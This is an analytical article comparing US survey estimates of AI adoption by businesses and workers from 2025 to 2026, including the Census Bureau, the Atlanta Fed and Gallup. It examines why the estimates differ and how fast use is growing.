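The same answers from the same businesses produce a rate of 20% if each business counts equally, or 31% if businesses are weighted by employment. If every business with 250 or more employees stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall by a third of a point and the employment-weighted rate by 21 points. Changing the assumed 26% by six points in either direction moves the employment-weighted rate by less than half a point.

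The 31% is close to the 32% in the Census Bureau's working paper, but partly by luck, because the paper covers November 2025 to January 2026, when AI use was lower. Willison's chart of the bureau's data shows that about 30% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI then. Repeating the calculation with that rate and slightly lower assumptions for the other groups gives an employment-weighted rate of about 26%, six points below the paper's.

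Differences among firms in the top group probably explain most of the six points. The table treats a firm with 300 employees and one with 300,000 as equally likely to use AI. If the biggest companies use it more, as seems likely, AI-using firms account for a larger share of the group's employment than of its firms. To reach 32% overall, about 41% of the top group's employment would have to be in businesses that use AI, compared with the roughly 30% of businesses in the group that did.

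The working paper finds that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Weighting those firms by employment raises the range to 60% to 70%, so even among very large firms, the ones with the most employees are more likely to use AI.

Both rates have risen since. Willison gives averages for the six surveys up to October 4, 2026, and these cover every size group:

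- 250 or more employees: 40.7%
- 100 to 249: 33.5%
- 50 to 99: 27.9%
- 20 to 49: 23.8%
- 10 to 19: 22.1%
- 5 to 9: 21.1%
- 1 to 4: 23.3%

AI use varies little by size among businesses with fewer than 50 employees. The four size groups in that range are within three percentage points of each other, and the smallest businesses use AI slightly more than those with 5 to 19 employees. This fits the economists' finding that leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees hardly changes the US rate.

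Weighting these figures by number of firms gives about 23%, the same as the average of the bureau's published national rates for those six surveys. Weighting them by employment gives about 34%. If that estimate is still too low by as much as it was in the winter, the true figure is nearer 40%.

That is still only about half of the 78% that the Atlanta Fed found when it surveyed executives in November 2025. Only a select group of employers came close to that figure in the Census Bureau's data for the same winter. Even among very large firms in the three sectors that use AI most, at most 70% of employment was in businesses that reported using it.

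## Why do other surveys find far more AI adoption among employers?

The estimate that 78% of employment is in businesses that use AI comes from the Atlanta Fed's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which 1,032 executives answered in November 2025. The Census Bureau's comparable figure for that winter is 32%.

Rough calculations can account for about half of that gap. The rest probably comes from differences in who answered and what they counted as AI, but no published data show how much each contributes.

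The 32% is also lower than the share of workers who say in surveys that they use AI, which would be impossible if every business whose staff use AI counted as an AI user.

### What the Atlanta Fed asked, and whom

According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the SBU gave executives a list of AI technologies and asked which of them, if any, their business "currently" uses. The seven options were data processing using machine learning, image processing using machine learning, text generation using large language models, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A firm that selected at least one counted as an AI user.

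About 70% of the people who answer the SBU are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The Atlanta Fed recruits them by phone, checks who they are and doesn't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues see this as an advantage, because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors. In an earlier version of their paper, they raise this objection to a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that 88% of organizations use AI.

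The SBU's figures of 78% for any AI and 54% for large language models are weighted by employment. Allen reports that the rates are 69.4% and 46.4% when each responding firm counts equally. Even these lower rates aren't estimates for all US firms, because the SBU deliberately includes many large ones. Firms with 250 or more employees gave 27% of the responses but make up only 0.9% of US firms.

The Atlanta Fed's own researchers sometimes describe a share of employment as a share of firms. For example, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% "of US firms" are using AI, but the figure is a share of employment.

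Yotzov and colleagues argue that the SBU is representative because ten years of its sales and employment data track official figures. But they first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and variability as the official series, so the match shows only that the two rise and fall together. Firms that join a central bank's panel could still use more AI than firms that don't.

Yotzov and colleagues also report results from executives in three other countries, who answered the same question between November 2025 and January 2026. The rate was 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, and the average for all four countries was 69%. The Australian figure is unweighted, which probably makes it look low beside the others. These results show that high rates are not unique to the Atlanta Fed's panel. But all four surveys use the same question and focus on senior executives, so if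 that approach overstates AI use, it probably does so in all of them.

### Does the mix of firms explain the gap?

Allen gives several possible reasons why the surveys differ. He thinks the most important is that they sample different mixes of firms and count different things, such as firms or workers. The others are question wording, how substantial AI use must be before people report it, how much the respondent knows, and the wish to give an answer that sounds good.

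Allen compares the SBU's 78% with the Census Bureau's firm-weighted 18%, a gap of 60 points. Weighting the Census Bureau's results by employment closes only 14 of those points.

The SBU's unweighted rate of 69.4% supports the same conclusion. Firms with 100 or more employees gave 47% of the responses. Even if all of them used AI, at least 42% of the smaller firms must have used it too to produce that overall rate. In the Census Bureau's survey that winter, the rate among firms with fewer than 100 employees was about 18%, so the two surveys differ by more than a factor of two for small firms as well.

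### Wording and the list of technologies

The SBU's list probably raised its figure because it gave executives seven chances to recognize something their firm uses. The Census Bureau mentions machine learning as an example of AI but doesn't ask about it separately. Counting only large language models would lower the SBU's figure by 24 points to 54%, which is still 22 points above the Census Bureau's figure for AI of any kind.

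Robotics and autonomous vehicles can't have added much to the total, though they may look like the most questionable entries. A factory could tick "robotics" for a welding arm that uses no AI, but across the four countries only 9% of firms reported using robotics and 3% autonomous vehicles, compared with about 30% each for machine learning on data and for visual content.

The SBU also asks what a firm "currently" uses, while the Census Bureau asks about the last two weeks. If one in five businesses that use AI hadn't used it in that period, as assumed earlier, removing the time limit would raise the 32% to 40%.

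A list of technologies can't be the only reason executives report so much more AI use, because they also report high rates when they see no list. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked Texas executives, "Is your firm currently using AI?" According to the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of the 313 respondents said yes. Even among manufacturers the figure was 57%, though only 74 of them responded. The Census Bureau's rate for manufacturing was about 12% the previous winter.

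### How much use is enough?

The Dallas Fed also asked how widely firms use AI. Of the 203 AI-using firms that answered, 26% were only testing it, 52% said a small share of employees used it regularly, and 21% said many employees did. As shares of all the firms surveyed, the results look very different depending on what counts:

- Any use, including tests: 66%.
- Regular use by at least a small share of employees: about 49%.
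- Regular use by many employees: about 14%.

The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports on a similar survey of firms in Arkansas and parts of six neighboring states. In May 2026, 34% of those firms said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25% said they were testing it. All of these firms would count as adopters under a broad enough definition. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and conclude that most firms don't use AI "very intensively or at all".

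Many respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as using AI. An executive at a Texas beverage or tobacco manufacturer told the Dallas Fed that the company hadn't found big uses for AI, but that he or she sometimes used it for help with writing. The executive could reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether the company uses AI.

Allen suggests that businesses in the Census Bureau's survey may interpret AI use narrowly because they got used to the old question, which asked only about "producing goods or services". If so, the reported adoption rate should have jumped when the bureau drew a new sample in July 2026, since most of those businesses had probably never seen the old question. But the rate averaged about 23% in the six surveys to early October, only about three points more than in the spring. Some of that rise must reflect real growth, so habit explains very little of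 the gap with other surveys.

Businesses leave out some AI use that they know about, since more of them report use by their workers than by the business itself. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts worker use at 41% when weighted by employment, compared with the 32% for business use. Even if no business had reported both kinds of use, the two figures would add up to 73%, below the SBU's 78%.

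### Do executives know more, or claim more?

Yotzov and colleagues think senior executives are the best people to ask about a firm's use of AI. In the earlier version of their paper, they say respondents to the Census Bureau's survey are typically not executives and may not know whether their firm uses AI. Allen agrees that this may matter but doubts it is the main cause of the gap, because people who don't know can say so, and only 10% to 11% do.

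That reasoning applies only to people who realize they don't know. Someone in accounts may confidently answer "no" while the marketing team uses AI every day. An executive is more likely to have heard about it, especially if the company bought the software.

Across the four countries, 72% of the executives surveyed used AI themselves in a typical working week, close to the 69% who said their firm used it. Some may have counted their own use as their firm's, although the similar percentages don't prove it.

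Allen's last explanation is that leaders may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. Leaders who mainly wanted to impress would probably also claim that AI had made their firms more productive, but 91% of the US executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity over the past three years. That makes widespread boasting less likely, though some executives could still report that their firm uses AI when only a few people there use a chatbot.

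Payment records avoid this problem because they don't depend on survey answers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, about twice the Census Bureau's rate. The data appear to come from Ramp, a provider of company cards and payment software, so they would cover Ramp's customers rather than a random sample of US businesses. They would also count a business with a single AI subscription but miss one whose staff use only free chatbots.

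By a rough estimate, three of these differences together would raise the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate from 32% to 54%. Removing the two-week limit would raise it to about 40%. Leaving out respondents who don't know, if they account for 11% of employment, would raise it to 45%. Counting businesses that report AI use only by their workers would add another nine points.

That still leaves 24 of the 46 points unexplained. The list of technologies, the seniority of the respondents and the kinds of firms that join a central bank's panel could each explain several of them. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask a random part of the Census Bureau's sample the SBU's question.

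### What employees say about their employers

Gallup asks employees whether their organization has integrated AI technology or tools "to improve organizational practices". Kemp reports that 41% said yes in February 2026, and Gallup reports that the figure had reached 49% by August.

Large employers count for more in a survey of workers because they have more employees to answer it. Gallup's figure is therefore closer to an employment-weighted rate than to a share of organizations.

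| | Census Bureau, BTOS supplement | Atlanta Fed, SBU | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 to January 2026 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Who answers | One person for each business | Mostly senior executives | Employees |
| What counts | AI in any business function | Any of seven AI technologies | AI "to improve organizational practices" |
| Share of employment in AI-using organizations | 32% | 78% | 41%, with about 20% unsure |

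Kemp reports that in the second quarter of 2026, one in five employees didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI, the same share as in earlier quarters. Gallup has offered "don't know" as an answer only since the third quarter of 2025. Before that, some employees who weren't sure presumably guessed. Gallup warns that the older results aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

If none of the unsure employees worked for an organization that had integrated AI, the February figure would stay at 41%. If all of them did, it would be about 61%. Leaving them out gives 51%. All three figures are above the Census Bureau's 32% and well below the SBU's 78%. Gallup's wording is also more demanding than the SBU's. A nurse whose hospital uses AI only to read scans in another department might answer no to Gallup, while the hospital's finance chief might tick "image processing" on the SBU.

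In August, 49% of employees said their organization had integrated AI, but the share of organizations that have done so is probably much lower. In the Census Bureau's data, the adoption rate is 32% when weighted by employment and 18% when every business counts equally. If the same ratio held here, about 28% of organizations would have integrated AI.

### More AI users than the firm rate allows

If a business counted as an AI user whenever at least one employee used AI for work, everyone who uses AI at work would belong to an AI-using business, along with any colleagues who don't use it. The employment-weighted adoption rate for businesses would therefore be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI.

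The Census Bureau's 32% is lower than all the headline estimates for workers in early 2026, which were 38% from Pew, 43% from the RPS, 50% from Gallup and 55% from the bureau's own HTOPS. The different dates don't explain the gap, since the RPS estimate was already 41% in November 2025. Counting occasional users doesn't fully explain it either, because 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week.

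The conflict is larger than those three points, because not everyone at an AI-using business uses AI. If 60% of workers at these businesses had used it that week, they would make up 19% of all workers. Another 16% of all workers would have to be AI users at businesses that report no AI use, which means that almost one in four people at those businesses had used it.

The SBU's figures don't have this problem. Its 78% is above every estimate for workers, and its 54% for large language models is above the RPS's 41% for generative AI. The Census Bureau's 41% for businesses whose workers use AI in their tasks only just matches the RPS's figure, so both can be right only if practically everyone at those businesses uses AI.

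Government workers can't be the main explanation, although the worker surveys include them and the Census Bureau's survey leaves out public administration. If they make up 15% of workers and no more than 32% of other workers use AI, 105% of government employees would have to use generative AI to produce the RPS's 43%. They also don't explain the gap between the two business surveys, because the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* (2026) leaves out government too.

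Some respondents don't know whether their business uses AI. If they accounted for 11% of employment and all their businesses used AI, the 32% would rise to 43%, which would match the RPS but still fall short of Gallup and HTOPS. Their share of employment could be higher than 11%, since it is harder to know what everyone does at a large company, but their businesses probably don't all use AI.

**Employees may use AI without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments**, which people often call "shadow AI". Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found a fair amount of it. He doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high adoption. But that argument depends on the SBU being right, and the people who answer the Census Bureau's survey may still be unaware of their colleagues' AI use.

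In Gallup's February survey, 50% of employees used AI, but only 41% said their organization had integrated it. At least 9% of employees, or almost one in five AI users, must therefore have used AI while answering "no" or "don't know" about their organization. If 70% of the employees at AI-adopting organizations used it themselves, the figure would be about 21% of employees, or two in five AI users. Not all of this use is secret or against the rules, since a manager may be happy for staff to use ChatGPT even if the organization hasn't "integrated" any AI.

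AI built into suppliers' software can't explain why the workers' figures are higher than the estimates for businesses. One Texas lender told the Dallas Fed that much of its AI comes through vendors and that employees are only starting to realize it. Such hidden use lowers the estimates for businesses, but workers who haven't noticed it don't report it either.

Much of the difference is probably AI use that businesses know about but leave out of their answers to the Census Bureau. The best evidence comes from small businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which half of small-business workers used AI at work. That is higher than the Census Bureau's rate for any size of business, even in the autumn of 2026, so the figures conflict however the Foundation defines a small business.

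The owner of a business with four employees would almost certainly notice if half the staff used a chatbot. An owner who still answers "no" when asked whether the business uses AI probably doesn't count the employees' use as the business's own.

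## Do the surveys agree on how fast use is growing?

A survey can overestimate or underestimate AI use and still measure growth well, as long as its error stays about the same from one round to the next. If volunteers always report five points more AI use than other workers, a survey of volunteers will be five points too high in every round, but the change it measures between rounds will be right.

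Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) agree closely on growth. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers using AI rose 12 percentage points in Gallup's survey and 10 in the RPS. A third survey of workers, which repeats the RPS question, found that use leveled off in late 2025.

### Gallup and the RPS side by side

The 2023 figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, and the later Gallup figures come from Kemp's quarterly reports and Gallup's results page. The RPS figures come from FRED, where the series ran through the second quarter of 2026 as of the St. Louis Fed's August update.

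| Quarter | Gallup, daily | Gallup, frequent | Gallup, total | RPS, any use for job | Gap between Gallup's total and the RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 4% | 11% | 21% | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 8% | 19% | 40% | 35.1% | 4.9 points |
| Q3 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% | 37.4% | 7.6 points |
| Q4 2025 | 12% | 26% | 46% | 40.7% | 5.3 points |
| Q1 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% | 43.4% | 6.6 points |
| Q2 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% | 45.2% | 6.8 points |
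| Q3 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% | – | – |

The gap between the two surveys stays between about five and eight points and averages just over six. Its largest change, from 4.9 to 7.6 points, is smaller than the roughly 3.5-point change that chance alone could produce. The figures are therefore consistent with a constant gap, which suggests a lasting difference in what the two surveys measure.

The figures also fit a gap that widens slowly. Gallup's total grew by 30% over the year and the RPS's by 29%, so the RPS may consistently count about 87% of the people Gallup counts. In that case, the gap would reach eight points once Gallup's total reached 60%. Five quarters of data are too few to tell these two patterns apart.

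The RPS figure for the second quarter of 2025 is less reliable because the survey changed the order of its questions that August and its economists corrected older results upward. Starting a quarter later largely avoids this problem, and the surveys still agree. From the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, use rose 7.8 points in the RPS and seven points in Gallup's survey.

### Could the rise to 50% be chance?

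Gallup's estimate of the share of US workers who use AI rose from 46% in autumn 2025 to 50% in February 2026. Fortune (2026) puts the autumn sample at more than 22,000 workers, close to February's 23,717, so both results have a margin of error of about ±0.9 points. The 4-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points.

Because Gallup rounds its results, the actual rise was between three and five points. Even three points is more than twice the margin, so chance can't explain the rise. Gallup draws on the same panel each time, and if many of the same people answered in both quarters, the measured change is more reliable than this calculation suggests.

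The rise from 50% to 52% is probably real, but the one-point rises from 45% to 46% and from 52% to 53% could be chance. Kemp rightly called total use "flat" in the fourth quarter of 2025.

The rise in February could be real without adoption having suddenly sped up. Gallup's total rose one point in the autumn and four in the winter, while the RPS rose 3.4 points and then 2.7. Over the two quarters, Gallup gained five points and the RPS about six. Most likely, Gallup's autumn reading was slightly low, which made the next rise look steeper. If the true autumn figure was 47%, use grew by two points and then by three.

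The RPS sample is too small to reliably measure the change in any single quarter. Chance alone could shift the difference between two of its readings by about 3.3 points, which is more than most of its quarterly rises. Its 10-point rise over the year is well outside that range.

### Does crossing 50% mean anything?

Kemp described the February result as the first time Gallup had found that half of employed adults used AI in their role. The margin of error was almost one point either way, so the true share could have been just above or just below half. The second-quarter reading of 52% was the first clearly above half.

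When AI use passes 50% also depends on who counts as a user. If Gallup included people who use AI once a year or less, its total would have passed 50% in late 2025. The RPS estimate, at 45.2% and rising about 2.5 points a quarter, would reach 50% around the end of 2026. Gallup's share of frequent users was 32% in August 2026, up nine points in a year, and at that pace would reach 50% in the summer of 2028.

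The national total passed 50%, but AI use varies widely by type of work. In Gallup's survey from late 2025, 66% of employees who could do their jobs remotely used AI, compared with 32% of those who could not. The figure was 77% in technology and 33% in retail.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, with growth fastest when use reaches half its eventual ceiling. For AI use at work, 50% is the halfway point only if every worker eventually uses AI. If the ceiling is 80%, Gallup's series reached the halfway point in spring 2025, when it stood at 40%.

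### Frequent use has grown faster than total use

In Gallup's surveys, the share of US workers who use AI at all grew to two and a half times its mid-2023 level by August 2026. Over the same period, the share who use it frequently almost tripled, and the share who use it daily quadrupled.

The share of employees who use AI only a few times a month or a few times a year rose from 10% in mid-2023 to 21% two years later. This share, calculated by subtracting frequent users from total users, has stayed between 20% and 22% since. From the second quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, total users and frequent users both rose by 13 points, so frequent users account for all of the net growth in that period.

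The group of occasional users stays the same size if non-users try AI about as quickly as occasional users become frequent ones. A stable group therefore doesn't mean that people go straight from never using AI to using it several times a week. Gallup could check by following individual panel members from one survey to the next, but its published totals don't show how each person's use changed.

Once most people in an industry use AI, total use can level off while frequent use keeps growing. In the technology industry, total use rose from 76% to 77% in the last quarter of 2025, while frequent use rose from 50% to 57%.

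The RPS question about the past week allows a partial check. According to Poleg, who charts the RPS data, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week rose from about 30% in late 2024 to almost 40% in the second quarter of 2026. But these weekly users made up about 87% of all RPS users in both November 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so weekly use grew only as fast as total use between those dates.

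Gallup's data look similar over those two quarters, when the share of its users who use AI frequently barely moved, from 57% to 58%. Most of the increase came earlier, from about 48% in the spring of 2025. That increase does not fit easily with the RPS finding that average hours of use per user have been flat since November 2024, because people who use AI on more days should spend more time on it unless they use it more briefly each time.

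### The survey that found a plateau

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds conflicting trends in recent surveys of generative AI use at work. Gallup and the RPS show continued increases, while Hartley and colleagues report a decrease.

The surveys disagree even though Hartley and colleagues copied the RPS question word for word. They surveyed 25,146 people through the survey company Dynata, in six quarterly rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. In their survey, adoption reached about 30% of workers by the end of March 2025 and the mid-to-high 30s later that year, then slipped slightly at the end of 2025, at about the time the RPS had its largest quarterly rise.

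Hartley and colleagues point out that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" were also falling. That is weak evidence about use at work, because people who use a chatbot every day tend to open the app or a bookmark rather than search for its name.

Chance may account for part of the decline. Rounds averaged about 4,200 respondents, so a two-point difference could be chance even before weighting, which adds to the uncertainty. A change in the mix of occupations sampled could also contribute. Hartley and colleagues adjust for broad groups by age, education and race, while the RPS also adjusts for occupation. If one round happened to include fewer office workers than the round before, the Hartley weights would only partly correct for it, and measured AI use would fall.

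Their questionnaire also asks whether people have heard of generative AI before asking whether they use it. In an RPS experiment, this order lowered reported use. It could make their figures too low, but it would produce a false plateau only if the effect grew over time.

Gallup's total barely moved in late 2025 either, so growth may really have slowed for a few months. But Gallup's much larger survey then found a clear rise in February and further gains by August, which makes a lasting plateau unlikely.

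### Growth among employers

The Census Bureau's business survey, the BTOS, rose more slowly at first. Kent Applied's table of the results allows a fair comparison over time, because an average of six consecutive surveys includes each of the bureau's six panels once:

- November 2025 to January 2026: 17.9% of businesses used AI.
- February to mid-April: 18.9%.
- Mid-April to mid-July: 20.8%.
- Mid-July to early October: 23.3%.

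Business adoption sped up during 2026, with the rate rising by 1 percentage point, then 1.9, then 2.5. All six surveys in the last average used the new sample from July, but the change of sample doesn't seem to have caused the increase, since the rate was 21.5% in the old sample's last survey and 21.8% in the new sample's first.

The business rate rose 5.4 points from the first average to the last, while Gallup's total rose seven points between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Relative to its starting level, though, business use grew faster, by 30% compared with 15% for workers.

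AI use grew more among larger employers. The U.S. Census Bureau found that between December and May, use rose among businesses with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones, which held the overall rate down. In Willison's averages, businesses with 250 or more employees gained about ten points between early in the year and October. The rough employment-weighted estimate rose from about 26% to 34%, a rise much closer to the growth among workers.

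The share of employees who told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI also rose, from 37% in August 2025 to 49% a year later. That 12-point gain compares with eight points for employees' own use. Half of the 12 points came in a single quarter, when the share rose from 41% to 47%.

Kemp argues that this jump reflects real adoption and not just greater awareness, because the share answering "don't know" stayed at one in five. But a steady "don't know" share doesn't rule out greater awareness, since an employee who wrongly answered "no" in February could have learned about the company's AI tools by May and switched to "yes" without ever being unsure. Still, business adoption also sped up in the Census Bureau's data that spring, which supports Kemp's reading.

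### Figures that don't form a trend

Several surveys changed their questions between 2025 and 2026. Treating the old and new figures as one series would show changes in AI use that didn't happen, or hide some that did.

| Survey | Date of change | What changed | What the joined figures would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | November 2025 | "Any of its business functions" replaced "producing goods or services" | A jump of about seven points, nearly all from the wording |
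| BTOS | October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" replaced "artificial intelligence", with new examples | A dip from 24.6% to 24.2%, which may hide larger effects that cancel out |
| Gallup's question about employers | August 2025 | Gallup added "don't know" as an answer | A fall from 44% to 37% in three months |
| Pew's question about chatbots | By February 2026 | Pew asked about chatbots in general, where its 2025 figure was for ChatGPT | A rise from 34% to 49% of adults, partly from the broader question |
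| HTOPS | March 2026 | Workers' own job tasks replaced use by anyone in the household | A fall from 57% to 55%, between two different populations |
| RPS | August 2025 | The question about use no longer followed one about awareness | A false rise of five or six points, unless the older figures include the correction |

A change in the answer options can create a misleading trend, as it did for Gallup's employer question. Kemp reports that 44% said yes in May 2025. In August, after Gallup added a "don't know" option, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 23% didn't know. Among those who answered yes or no, 48% said yes, so the apparent fall comes from the new option.

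Growth can still be measured separately before and after a change in the question. Under Gallup's old employer question, the share saying yes rose 11 points in the year to May 2025, about as fast as the 12 points under the new one. Under the Census Bureau's old question, the share also grew steadily, from the 3.7% that Tabarrok gives for September 2023 to about 10% two years later. About a third of the 21-point rise from that 3.7% to 25.0% in November 2026 comes from the change of wording in November 2025.
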